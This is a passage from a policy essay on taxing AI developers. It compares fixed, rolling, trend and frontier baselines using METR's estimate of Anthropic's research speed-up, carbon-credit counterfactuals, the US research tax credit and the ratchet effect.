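A blend also cannot exceed its largest member. If the taxed developer scores 170 on a capability index and its rivals score 165 and 160, no set of weights produces 170, so the method fails for the main target of a levy on leading developers. Researchers can match on growth instead of levels, but that again assumes that firms speed up and slow down together. Copying and displacement also distort a blend. If 20 units of displaced work went to firm A, the blend would rise by 10 units and the estimated effect would rise from 30 to 40.

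### METR's measurement of Anthropic

The closest real attempt to measure how far a developer has departed from its own trend is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. It estimated how much AI speeds up AI research, and no tax depended on the result. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

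METR had no comparison group, so it used Anthropic's own progress from March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. It measured progress on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. According to the website Globaia, scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year after it. METR put the ratio at 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering the interviews and other internal data, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the baseline period. It said a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

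Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. The table shows how these ratios would affect a levy of $10 million on each point of progress above the reference trend. It uses a recent pace of 29 points a year throughout. This is a simplification, because a different analysis could change the recent slope as well as the earlier one.

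| Ratio | Implied reference trend | Excess in one year | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest of METR's variants) | 26.4 points | 2.6 points | $26 million |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 20.7 points | 8.3 points | $83 million |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 15.3 points | 13.7 points | $137 million |
| 2.9 (highest of METR's variants) | 10 points | 19 points | $190 million |

The highest bill is more than seven times the lowest, for the same company in the same year.

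METR offered two readings of the 1.4 ratio. Anthropic may have trailed the leading models in 2025, in which case its early trend was unusually slow and some of its later speed came from catching up. The lower ratio would then be closer to the truth. Or other developers may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks than Anthropic did, which would make 1.4 too low. A tax office would have to settle this before billing anyone. Under the first reading, if it used a baseline drawn from Anthropic's own past, it would tax Anthropic for reaching a level its rivals had already reached.

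The estimate also depends on unreleased models. According to Globaia, Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a lower ratio mainly because it left out newer unreleased models, and thezvi puts that earlier figure at about 1.7. He adds that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old pace. An office without access to internal models would therefore have set a lower charge and might have found no change in trend.

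The levy owed in later years depends on whether progress jumped once or sped up. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart with a one-time jump when Mythos arrived. With that jump included, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if Mythos took ten weeks to affect research. dprkay concedes that METR's evidence rules out a jump with no change in slope.

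Suppose a developer's reference trend is 15 points a year. If the developer jumps by 6 points and then improves by 24 a year, it is 15 points above the trend after one year, 24 after two and 33 after three. If it has no jump and improves by 29 a year, it is 14, 28 and 42 points above. The two cases would be hard to tell apart from the first year's data, but by the third year they would differ by 9 points, worth $90 million at $10 million a point.

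METR worked in favorable conditions, since Anthropic had invited the assessment and two of the company's researchers met METR's team often. If the level of a tax had depended on the result, Anthropic would have had reason to argue for the highest possible reference trend. Even without that incentive, its account was more modest than METR's, which judged that Anthropic's public August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL.

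More staff would not necessarily have narrowed the range. METR's work took about 28 weeks of one person's time, and any tax authority could assign many times that. The uncertainty came from the short series of models, benchmarks on which the strongest models were nearing the maximum score, and the choice of reference. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's warning that models trained too closely to the benchmarks could also have inflated the result.

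### What caused the departure

A legislature worried about AI improving itself might want to tax only the part of the speed-up that AI causes. METR guessed that about 80 percent of the current speed-up was due to AI, but called the figure substantially uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

A tax calculation needs a rule for applying the 80 percent. With a reference trend of 15 points a year and an actual pace of 29, the simplest rule attributes 80 percent of the 14-point difference to AI, or about 11 points. But speed-ups from different causes may multiply. In that case, if the pace doubles, AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Globaia reports that the AI Futures Project also put AI's contribution at about 1.7. With that factor, AI adds between 10 and 11 points a year to the 15-point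 trend, so the choice of rule matters less here than the 80 percent itself.

METR reached its figure partly by ruling out other explanations. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR first ruled out training compute, then reasoned that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it has lasted. METR could not publish all its evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

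The industry's record gives some reason to doubt that step. OpenAI's faster pace, which began in 2024, also lasted, and nostalgebraist points out that nobody attributed it to AI agents, which were then too weak to help much. On this view, Anthropic's later change of pace may also come from large-scale training of reasoning models. The cause of the 2024 change is hard to isolate because, as Epoch AI notes, developers began using more compute to run their models, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and introduced reasoning models within the same few months.

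Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed, and informal polls on the company's Slack produced estimates as high as 12 times, according to EconoTimes. METR gave these estimates little weight because people had not thought about them for long. The estimates may also reflect how fast researchers write code rather than the company's overall progress, which also depends on how long experiments take to run. dprkay counted eleven researchers quoted in METR's report, two of whom named hiring as a main factor.

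These disputes would matter less for a levy on all excess progress, whatever its cause. A levy on only AI-caused progress would require estimating each year how much of the excess AI caused. METR's best attempt at this was a guess, even though it had access that no outside group had had before.

### Forests and carbon credits

Governments and companies have already paid billions of dollars against estimated counterfactuals, in the market for carbon credits. A credit represents one metric ton of carbon dioxide kept out of the air. The seller's project earns:

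credits = baseline emissions − actual emissions

Projects that protect tropical forests, known as REDD+, are among the largest sellers of carbon credits. Each project forecasts how much forest would disappear without it, then claims credits for the difference between the forecast and the actual loss.

West and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, checked these forecasts against synthetic controls for 26 projects in six countries. For each project, they combined unprotected areas that had resembled the project area in earlier years, such as 2005 to 2009, weighting them so that their past deforestation matched the project's. They then compared deforestation in the project and in the combined areas through 2020, and found no significant reduction for most projects.

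One Peruvian project, number 2278, had a baseline loss of about 13,300 hectares of forest and was expected to earn 5.9 million credits. By the synthetic control estimate, it avoided no deforestation and so would have earned no credits. Across the projects with enough data, only 6.1 percent of the expected credits corresponded to reduced deforestation.

A rebuttal, *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023), reproduced the 6.1 percent figure and then corrected what it identified as mistakes. West and colleagues had calculated the credits per hectare of saved forest by dividing each project's expected credits by the hectares in its baseline. According to the rebuttal, they used the wrong baseline area for some projects. With the corrected area, each hectare saved by project 2278 would be worth 468 credits instead of 443. That project's total doesn't change, because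 West and colleagues estimated that it had saved no hectares, but the corrections together raise the overall share from 6.1 to about 10 percent.

The rebuttal's other, more serious criticism concerns how well the synthetic controls match the projects. A synthetic control is credible only if it still tracks the project in years that the researchers did not use to build it, before the project could have had any effect. The rebuttal counted a control as failing this test if its deforestation in the last year of the test period differed from the project's by more than 0.5 percent of the project's area. If a control had already drifted that far, a later gap, or the absence of one, is weak evidence about the project. The 10 percent figure is therefore not settled either. Much of the credited forest may never have been in danger, but specialists still dispute the comparison areas used to estimate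 how much, even though they have long satellite records and a whole region of forest to choose from, whereas a tax office would have only a handful of developers.

Displacement also occurs in forest protection, where carbon-market specialists call it leakage. If loggers kept out of a protected forest move to one next door, the neighboring forest shrinks and makes the project look more effective than it is. Customers displaced by a levy on one developer inflate the levy's measured effect in the same way.

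### Wind farms that would have gone ahead

*Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer, Dechezleprêtre and Glachant, 2021) studies wind farms in India without estimating a full counterfactual path. The farms sold credits under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations program that let rich countries meet part of their climate targets by paying for projects in poorer ones. To qualify, an investor had to show that the project would not have gone ahead without the credits.

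The test was to look for subsidized wind farms that were more attractive investments than wind farms investors had built without credits. If investors built a less profitable farm without them, they almost certainly would have built the more profitable one too. By this test, 52 percent of the approved credits went to projects that investors would very likely have built anyway. This figure is a minimum, because the method detects only the obvious cases.

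A tax office could use the same reasoning without knowing any developer's untaxed path. Under a levy that exempts ordinary growth, a developer might claim that it would have built a new data center anyway, so the baseline should be higher. The claim would be doubtful if other developers had canceled more profitable data centers for lack of customers. This comparison requires many similar investments with known costs and returns. Data centers meet that requirement better than frontier models do, because a company trains only a few frontier models a year.

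### The refrigerant plants

In the wind farm case, investors misrepresented what they would have done. Some chemical plants went further and changed their output. Plants that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, which the program rated 11,700 times as warming as carbon dioxide. Burning the gas was cheap, and each ton burned earned 11,700 credits.

The baseline was the amount of waste gas the plant would have released, which depended on how much refrigerant it made and its waste rate. At a waste rate of 3 percent, a plant that made 1,000 extra tons of refrigerant produced 30 extra tons of the waste gas, HFC-23, and could claim 351,000 credits, worth €3.5 million at €10 each. Michael Wara calculated in *Nature* in 2007 that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant.

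To guard against this problem, the program's rules limited both the waste rate and the quantity of refrigerant that a plant could claim for. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011), Lambert Schneider examined the plants' monitoring data and found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits. Total refrigerant production seemed to depend mainly on the program's rules, which suggests that plants produced up to the limit and no further. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss later found that Russian plants under a sister program raised their waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for the additional gas.

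Schneider could detect this because credits stopped and started while the plants kept running and recording data. An uninterrupted levy on AI developers would provide no such contrast. A legislature that wanted to learn how its levy affected developers could vary the rate on a published schedule, but developers would then move work into the years with lower rates, as in the example of training brought forward.

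### From credits to a tax

Both the seller of a credit and the payer of a levy benefit from a higher baseline. Suppose the price is $1 a unit and the true baseline is 200 units. A project that emits 150 units earns $50, and a developer that uses 250 units owes $50. If each persuades the authority to raise the baseline by 10 units, the project earns $10 more and the developer pays $10 less. Each also knows its own plans better than the authority does.

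The owner of a wind farm argued that it would not have built without the money, but a developer would argue that it would have expanded just as much without the levy, so its growth was ordinary. Its internal plans and promises to investors would support that argument, because fast-growing companies tend to have ambitious plans. A tax office that accepted business plans as evidence of the untaxed path would exempt whatever growth a company had planned.

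Under a levy, a developer can gain only so much by exaggerating its baseline. Once the baseline reaches 250 units, the developer owes nothing and gains nothing by raising it further, whereas a credit seller profits from every additional unit. The limit disappears if the government refunds firms below their baselines or lets them sell their unused allowance, because the levy then pays out as a credit scheme does.

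The other large difference is that participation in a credit scheme is voluntary, while a levy is compulsory. Suppose ten projects each emit 100 units and would have emitted 100 anyway. The authority's estimates are right on average, but it sets five baselines at 80 and five at 120. Only the five projects with baselines of 120 apply for credits, and they sell 100 credits without reducing their emissions. Under a levy with the same errors, the five firms with baselines of 120 owe nothing, and the five with baselines of 80 pay for 20 units each, so the government charges for 100 units of excess that does not exist. Errors that average out to zero therefore benefit the sellers in a credit scheme, while in a levy they benefit the treasury at the expense of developers whose baselines were set too low.

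Developers with a low estimate would have good reason to appeal, while those with a high one would accept it, so over time the remaining errors would probably favor the taxpayers. A developer could also avoid a low baseline by training its next model in another country, whereas a forest owner cannot move the forest.

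## How each kind of baseline changes what developers do

In year two of the worked example, the developer owes $150 whether its baseline is fixed at 100 units or set at last year's level, which was also 100. But the fixed baseline gives it a much stronger reason to hold back. Under either baseline, a 251st unit adds $1 to that year's tax. If the baseline is last year's level, the extra unit also raises next year's baseline from 250 to 251, which saves $1 a year later, so the developer loses only the use of $1 for a year.

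The effective marginal rate captures this difference. It is the tax that one more unit costs the firm once the firm has counted the unit's effect on later baselines. GAO's *Tax Policy* (2009), a report by the audit agency of the U.S. Congress, uses the same measure for a subsidy, dividing the change in the benefit by the change in spending. For a levy:

effective marginal rate = rate × (1 − present value of the units added to later baselines)

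To get the present value, the developer divides each unit added k years from now by (1 + r)^k, where r is the discount rate, the yearly return the developer requires on its money.

### What one more unit costs

A developer cannot change a fixed baseline, so it pays the full rate on each unit above it. The same is true of a trend baseline that the legislature announces in advance, although that baseline rises every year. The rate below the baseline is zero, so a developer at 150 units with a baseline of 200 can add 50 units without owing anything.

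If the baseline is last year's level, one more unit today adds one unit to next year's baseline and nothing to later ones:

rate × (1 − 1/(1 + r))

With a discount rate of 10 percent, this is 9 percent of the stated rate. The effective rate is the same for a permanent increase. A developer that runs one more unit every year from now on pays $1 in the first year and nothing after that, because each later year's baseline already includes the extra unit. At 10 percent, one unit a year forever is worth 11 units today, so the $1 comes to about 9 cents per unit.

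If the baseline is the average of the last three years, one more unit adds a third of a unit to each of the next three baselines:

rate × (1 − ⅓ × [1/(1 + r) + 1/(1 + r)² + 1/(1 + r)³])

This comes to 17 percent of the stated rate. It is higher than 9 percent because the developer waits longer to get its money back.

A legislature that wanted to exempt ordinary growth might multiply last year's level by an expected growth factor, g:

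rate × (1 − g/(1 + r))

If g is 2, the result is minus 82 percent. One more unit costs $1 this year and adds two units to next year's baseline, which are worth $1.82 today, so the levy rewards the developer for doing more. The rate is negative whenever the growth allowance exceeds the discount rate. Smaller allowances also weaken the levy. Adding the EU's 20 percent margin to a rolling three-year average, instead of to fixed base years, would cut the effective rate to half a percent of the stated one.

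How much extra activity a negative rate produces depends on what a unit costs to run. If a unit costs $10, a reward of 82 cents is a subsidy of about 8 percent. The developer would not run useless units for that, but it would do some work that was not quite worth doing without the subsidy. If a unit costs 50 cents, the same reward makes even useless units profitable.

If the trend is re-estimated every year from the developer's own last two years, running an extra unit can either raise or lower the developer's total levies. The developer that went from 100 units to 250 gets a baseline of 625 in year three. If it runs 251 units in year two instead, the year-three baseline rises by five units, because both its level and its growth rate are higher. But the year-four baseline falls by about six, because growth from year two to year three now looks slower. For a developer growing 2.5-fold a year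 and staying just above its baseline, the extra unit costs $1 in year two, saves $5 in year three, and costs about $6 in year four. The present value of that cost is about $1.60, more than the full rate. If the developer expects to be below its baseline in year four, it avoids the final cost, and the extra unit reduces its levies by about $3.50 in present value.

These calculations hold several things fixed. The developer is above its baseline this year and in every later year that the extra unit affects. The rate of the levy does not change, the law stays in force, and the extra unit does not alter the developer's later plans. Relaxing any one of the first three can change the answer considerably:

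| What changes, with last year's level as the baseline | Effective marginal rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% |
| The developer will be below its baseline next year | 100% |
| The developer is below its baseline this year but above it next year | −91% |
| The rate of the levy will rise by a fifth next year | −9% |
| There is an even chance that the legislature repeals the levy before next year | 55% |

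The third case matters for AI developers because their use of compute may fall between large training runs. In a slack year, extra units of compute are untaxed and raise the baseline for the next run. In the last case, the levy is a stronger deterrent when developers don't expect it to stay in place, because they cannot count on using the higher baseline.

A levy on growth above last year's level also does little to slow developers down. The developer in the worked example pays $525 in total to grow from 100 units to 625, whether it takes one year, two or ten, because the levy applies to each unit of growth only once. Growing more slowly only postpones payment. To tax speed itself, a legislature would need to set a higher rate for faster growth.

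A low effective rate can be an advantage if the government wants revenue, because it collects $525 while barely changing what the developer does. A tax on a true windfall also has little effect on behavior, since, as Gordon and Patel note, it leaves the investment behind the windfall intact. But a corrective levy is meant to change behavior, so it fails if the developer faces only 9 percent of the intended price.

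### The research credit of 1981

In 1981 the United States Congress created a subsidy with a rolling baseline. It was a tax credit of 25 percent, later 20, for a company's research spending above a base, its average spending over the previous three years. A higher base hurts the company, because the government pays for the excess instead of taxing it, but the arithmetic is otherwise the same. Extra spending in one year raises the base for the next three, so at a discount rate of 10 percent, a credit with a stated rate of 25 percent has an effective rate of about 4.3 percent.

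Estimates from company data were close to that or lower. Hall (1993), in *R&D Tax Policy During the 1980s*, examined roughly 1,000 manufacturing companies a year, which did about 85 percent of industrial research. The effective rate was around 4 percent for most of the decade. Altshuler (1988), in *A Dynamic Analysis of the Research and Experimentation Credit*, used tax returns and put the average effective rate for 1981 at less than a tenth of the stated rate. Altshuler's figure is lower partly because, as Hall notes, her sample included companies that did no research.

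The Treasury Department's *General Explanations FY1990*, published in February 1989, explained that research earning a company one dollar of credit reduced its credit by 33.3 cents in each of the next three years. The company had therefore only deferred its taxes.

For some companies the effective rate was negative. A company spending less than its base earned no credit on an extra dollar of research, but that dollar still raised its later bases. Companies growing very fast could lose too, because the law set the base at no less than half of current spending. If a company had more than doubled its research, only half of each extra dollar earned the 25 percent credit, for a gain of 12.5 cents. If its growth then slowed, the full dollar counted toward its next three bases and cost it 25 cents in later credits. Hall calculated that the share of companies with negative rates rose from 18 percent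 in 1981 to 31 percent in 1989, although those companies did only 11 percent of the research that year.

The rules also made it profitable to spend in bursts, as Gupta, Hwang and Schmidt point out in *An Analysis of the Availability and Incentive Effects* (2006). A company that spent $100 million every year earned no credit. If it had instead spent $100 million, $50 million, $50 million and $200 million over four years, its total would have been the same, but in the fourth year it would have had a base of $100 million and earned a credit of $25 million.

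Researchers disagreed about how much research the credit produced. Eisner, Albert and Sullivan (1984, quoted in Hall) studied 592 companies from 1980 to 1982 and were "unable to detect reliable evidence of a positive impact". GAO's *Tax Policy and Administration* (1989) estimated that from 1981 to 1985 the credit stimulated between $1 billion and $2.5 billion of research and cost $7 billion in revenue. Hall, however, concluded that the extra research exceeded the lost revenue.

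The dispute was mostly about how strongly companies respond to prices. GAO assumed that a 1 percent fall in the price of research raises spending on it by 0.2 to 0.5 percent, whereas Hall estimated a rise of about 1 percent. They nearly agreed on the effective rate, which GAO put at 3 to 5 percent. A levy with a rolling baseline could therefore still change developers' behavior if they were very sensitive to cost, but by much less than the stated rate suggests.

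### What Congress did about it

In 1989 the Treasury Department proposed replacing the rolling base with each company's average research spending from 1983 to 1987, increased every year in line with the national economy. Its key feature was that a company's current spending would no longer affect its future credits. Congress agreed but chose a different formula. From 1990, a company's base was its ratio of research spending to gross receipts in 1984 to 1988, multiplied by its average receipts over the previous four years. The Senate Finance Committee reasoned that businesses often set their research budgets as a fixed percentage of receipts.

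A fixed baseline concentrates the incentive on companies above it. In Hall's sample, the average effective rate rose from 2.2 percent in 1989 to 7.7 percent in 1990, and negative rates disappeared. But the share of companies below their base, which had no incentive, rose from 25 to 38 percent.

Gupta and colleagues followed 1,877 companies from 1981 to 1994. After the change, research spending relative to company size rose by about 11.6 percent among high-tech companies that could use the credit, 6.3 percent among companies in other industries that could use it, and 2.4 percent among companies that could not. The researchers estimate that the new credit produced $2.10 of research for each dollar of lost revenue. Comparing companies that could and could not use the credit probably overstates its effect, because companies qualified partly by increasing their research.

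By 2009 the fixed base rested on research spending up to 25 years old. GAO reported that about 71 percent of claimants in 2005 had bases so low that the 50 percent minimum applied, which cut their effective rate from 13 percent to 6.5 percent. More than half of the credit these companies earned was for research they would have done anyway.

In 2006 Congress added an alternative research credit with a weaker rolling base, worth 14 percent of spending above half of the three-year average. In a levy, the same baseline would preserve 59 percent of the stated rate, because one more unit adds a sixth of a unit to each of the next three baselines. It would also exempt less, so a developer with a steady 100 units a year would pay tax on 50 units instead of none.

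Copying the 1989 formula in a levy on AI compute would have the side effect of subsidizing AI sales. Suppose the levy is $1 per unit and allows each developer one untaxed unit per $100 of its average receipts over the previous four years. One more unit of compute adds the full $1 to the developer's tax. But an extra $100 of receipts adds a quarter of a unit to each of the next four baselines, a tax saving worth 79 cents today. A developer that used its compute for research without selling anything would get no allowance.

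### The ratchet effect

Economists first studied this problem in centrally planned economies. If a factory beats its production target, the planners set a higher target the next year, so its managers have a reason to hold back. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models a firm that weighs the reward for producing more now against the tougher targets that follow. A company faced the same choice under the 1981 research credit.

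With a levy, the government wants developers to limit their activity. If the developer in the worked example cuts its activity in year two from 250 units to 220, it saves $30 that year but pays $30 more the next year, because its baseline is then 30 units lower. The ratchet effect discourages the developer from cutting, just as it discouraged the factory from producing.

Weitzman's firm knew in advance how the planner would revise its targets. But in practice governments can change the rule after seeing how firms behave, as Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole pointed out in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983). In their model, a planner does not know whether a firm is efficient, and sets new terms for the second period after seeing what the firm produces in the first. An efficient firm can gain by producing as little as an inefficient one would, so that the planner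 keeps offering generous terms. To make the firm reveal its efficiency, the planner may have to pay more per unit in the first period than would be best if there were only one period.

They expected the same problem in taxation. An AI developer that had found a cheap way to use less compute might not use it fully, for fear that Congress would conclude from the cut that the developer could bear a stricter baseline.

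Even with a fixed baseline, a tax has less effect on developers' decisions if they expect Congress to reset the baseline. Suppose the tax is $1 per unit above the baseline, and a developer thinks Congress may replace the baseline next year with this year's level and keep it there for ten years. If Congress does, one more unit this year saves the developer $1 in each of those years, worth $6.14 today at a 10 percent discount rate. A one-in-six chance of this is enough to offset the $1 of tax on that unit and bring the effective rate down to zero.

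In the experiments in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), people held back substantially when an employer could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. Competition in the labor market nearly eliminated this ratchet effect, whether conditions favored employers or workers. A tax office faces no such competition unless the developer can move abroad. Competition between developers would not help either. A factory that holds back to keep its target low might lose business to a rival, which discourages it from holding back. But under a levy, both the ratchet effect and competition with rivals encourage a developer to run more.

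### How a fast-growing developer differs

The effective rates above use a discount rate of 10 percent, which suits an established company. Investors in a young AI developer may want a much higher return, which makes a saving next year worth less today. At a discount rate of 30 percent, the effective rate rises from 9 to 23 percent of the stated rate when the baseline is last year's level, and from 17 to 39 percent when it is a three-year average. A baseline of twice last year's level still rewards growth at any discount rate below 100 percent.

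The size of the whole bill also matters to a developer that is short of cash. The standard calculation assumes that a firm can borrow whatever it needs for worthwhile projects, so only the price of the next unit affects its decisions. Hall doubts this for research companies, which tend to fund themselves from income or by selling shares. She reasons that a company with taxes to pay but little cash would put each dollar of the credit into research. By the same reasoning, a developer short of cash might cut compute spending by a dollar for each dollar of tax. The levy on growth above last year's level takes $150 in year two, so it could have a far larger effect than a rate of 9 percent implies.

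Companies took several years to adjust fully to the research credit. Hall explains that salaries of scientists and engineers make up at least half of a typical research budget and that companies avoid abrupt changes in staff. A developer with a years-long commitment to a data center would also react slowly. Hall argues that short-lived tax measures are unlikely to be cost-effective, and Congress had extended the research credit 13 times by 2009 without making it permanent.

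A levy could have a limit like the one in the research credit, so that the baseline is never less than half of current activity. For a developer that grows 2.5-fold every year, this limit would apply every year, because the average of the previous three years is only 21 percent of current activity. The developer would pay on exactly half of its units, and one more unit would cost it half the stated rate. As long as the growth lasted, that extra unit would not change what the developer paid in later years.

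### Inflating the base years

A fixed baseline exposes developers to the full marginal rate only after the base years end. If a legislature announces a levy during its base year, extra activity in that year raises the baseline for as long as the levy lasts. With a levy of $1 per unit that runs for ten years after a single base year, one more unit in the base year saves tax worth $6.14 at a 10 percent discount rate. If the baseline is an average of four years and only the last is still open, the saving is $1.54. The refrigerant plants that raised their output of waste gas to earn more carbon credits responded to the same kind of incentive.

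The government can remove this incentive by choosing base years that ended before anyone expected the levy. Congress did this in 1989 by using 1984 to 1988, and the Wyden white paper follows the same principle in its exemption for data center assets that predate 2024. However, older base years make the baseline less accurate. For a developer that grows 2.5-fold a year, a base year that ended two years before the levy gives a baseline of only 16 percent of current activity.

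Taxpayers also shift activity around the date when a tax takes effect. In February 1989, the Treasury Department proposed a lower tax on capital gains, to start that July. It expected investors to postpone sales until then and estimated the lost revenue at $1.4 billion. Moving a large training run is harder than delaying a share sale, because chips and staff must be available in the other period. But developers would have more time to prepare if Congress debated a levy for several years, as it did with the research credit.

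### Waiting, installments and early jumps

If a trend baseline is known in advance, a developer can work out when a new model will become free of tax. Suppose a levy charges $10 million for each point by which a newly released model's capability score exceeds a trend that rises by 15 points a year. A developer with a finished model 10 points above the trend can release it now and pay $100 million, or wait eight months for the trend to catch up and pay nothing. Each month of delay saves $12.5 million, so the developer will wait only if delaying the release costs it less than that per month. It could still use the model internally while it waits.

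If the baseline is the developer's own best score from last year plus a margin of 10 points, the levy encourages release in installments. A developer whose new model beats last year's by 20 points owes $100 million if it releases the model at once. If it first sells a version that is 10 points better and releases the full model a year later, it owes nothing. Public scores would then rise more smoothly than the developer's actual research progress.

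A baseline set at twice the previous year's activity has the opposite effect and rewards a sharp early increase in activity. The table compares two paths that start from 100 units in year one.

| Year | Steady 2.5-fold growth | Baseline | Charge | Early jump, then doubling | Baseline | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 200 | $50 | 400 | 200 | $200 |
| 3 | 625 | 500 | $125 | 800 | 800 | $0 |
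| 4 | 1,563 | 1,250 | $313 | 1,600 | 1,600 | $0 |
| Total | 2,438 | | $488 | 2,800 | | $200 |

The developer that jumps early runs more AI in every year and pays less than half as much tax. A legislature could adopt this baseline with the reasonable aim of exempting growth up to a doubling, and end up encouraging faster growth than if it had no levy.

### Thresholds, splits and mergers

A developer near a baseline has a modest reason to stop there, since one more unit adds $1 in tax instead of nothing. If the unit earns $3 before tax, the developer runs it anyway. An entry threshold gives a much stronger reason to stop. Suppose the threshold is 100 units, the tax is $1 on every unit once the developer passes it, and each unit earns $3 before tax. At 100 units the developer keeps $300. At 120 it earns $360 and pays $120, leaving $240. It needs 150 units to get back to $300, so no developer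 has a reason to choose an amount between 100 and 150.

The Sanders bill would create a similar gap at its $200 million threshold. Because the government would receive half of the company, existing owners would be better off only if crossing the threshold more than doubled the company's value.

Some developers could reduce or avoid a levy with a threshold or a flat baseline by splitting up. If the levy is $1 per unit above a baseline of 100 units per company, a developer with 250 units pays $150. Two equal companies with the same combined total would pay $50 between them, and three would pay nothing. Congress anticipated this kind of maneuver with the research tax credit in 1981. According to GAO, a corporate group could have earned more credit without doing more research by moving spending from members with high bases to members with low ones. The law therefore treats companies under common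 control as a single taxpayer.

That rule would not always protect a levy's revenue. When each company's baseline comes from its own past, a company that exceeds its baseline may be able to buy one that has baseline to spare. Suppose a developer runs 250 units against a baseline of 200 and owes $50, while an unrelated company runs 40 units against a baseline of 100. If the developer buys that company, the group runs 290 units against a combined baseline of 300 and owes nothing. The second company's unused baseline would be worth up to $50 a year to the developer, even if its business was worthless. To prevent such purchases, the law could refuse to count an acquired company's unused baseline, but it would then also have to handle genuine mergers and companies that later separate.

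New companies also need a baseline, but they have no past record to base it on. For the research credit, Congress gave start-ups a standard base of 3 percent of receipts, then gradually replaced it with one based on their own record. If a levy gave new companies a generous standard baseline, it would tempt established developers to put each new model in a new subsidiary, unless the law treated the whole corporate group as one developer.

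### Rates and responses by type of baseline

The table gives the effective marginal rate as a share of the stated rate. Except where noted, the figures are for a developer that stays above its baseline under a law that does not change.

| Baseline | Discount rate 10% | Discount rate 30% | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with base years already over | 100% | 100% | Cut activity, or stop at the baseline if the extra units earn less than the tax |
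| Fixed, during a single base year before a ten-year levy | −614% | −309% | Inflate activity until the year ends |
| Trend announced in advance | 100% | 100% | Cut activity, or wait for the baseline to catch up |
| Any baseline the developer expects to stay below | 0% | 0% | Ignore the levy |
| Last year's level | 9% | 23% | Postpone some growth, and fill slack years to keep the baseline up |
| Average of the last three years | 17% | 39% | Make modest cuts, and fill slack years |
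| Average of the last three years plus 20% | 0.5% | 27% | Change almost nothing, unless short of cash |
| Half the average of the last three years | 59% | 70% | Cut activity, though less than under a fixed baseline |
| Twice last year's level | −82% | −54% | Expand early, then grow within the allowance |
| Trend re-estimated from the last two years, at 2.5-fold growth | 162% | 85% | Move activity between years, depending on when the developer expects to be below the baseline |

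## Baselines set by rivals and the most advanced models

Under a relative baseline, a developer pays according to how it compares with other firms, rather than with its own record or a published trend. The version people most often suggest for AI would charge a developer for raising the frontier, the highest capability any model has reached, but not for matching it.

### Paying to move the frontier

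James Lester, a forum reader, contrasted AI companies with motorists when he objected to Sammet and Wale's data tax, which depends on a model's absolute size. At their illustrative rate, a company would owe $1 billion for training a model with 175 billion parameters on 45 terabytes of text, the figures they give for ChatGPT. The tenth company to train such a model would owe the same amount. Lester doubted that training another such model would raise or lower catastrophic risk once much stronger models existed.

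His alternative, the moving threshold at 30 percent of a leading model's parameters, would still charge followers. If the leading model has 1,000 units of parameters, a newcomer that only equals it pays for the 700 units above the threshold. To charge only for moving the frontier, the government has to set the baseline at the frontier itself:

charge = rate × max(0, new model's score − highest score so far)

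If the most advanced model scores 100 and the tax is $1 for each point above that frontier, the first developer to release a model that scores 120 owes $20. A rival that releases an equal model the next day owes nothing, because the frontier is now 120. To avoid disputes over release dates, a tax office could apply last year's frontier to every release this year. Both developers would then owe $20, and models that match the new frontier would be untaxed only from the following year.

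A baseline set by the most advanced models needs no forecast, unlike a trend baseline, and it is the same for a start-up as for an established company. But it depends on a trustworthy capability score and on Lester's premise, which he described as an intuition, that the danger comes from a model's position relative to the best. That premise does not fit harms such as electricity demand, because the tenth data center strains the grid as much as the first.

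### When someone else would have done it anyway

Suppose two developers each reach 120 in the same year, and that without either of them the frontier would have stayed at 100. The natural measure of what one developer adds is:

contribution = frontier with the developer − frontier without it

Suppose two developers could each raise the frontier from 100 to 120 points on their own. Without the first, the second would still have brought it to 120, so by this measure the first contributed nothing. The same is true of the second. Together they added 20 points, but a levy on each developer's own contribution would raise no money.

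In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time, so neither made a counterfactual difference. He also imagines ten people who each copy and publish GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. If the first publication does all the damage, each of the ten can truthfully say that the damage would have happened without them.

AI companies make a similar argument. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic has said that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is", according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

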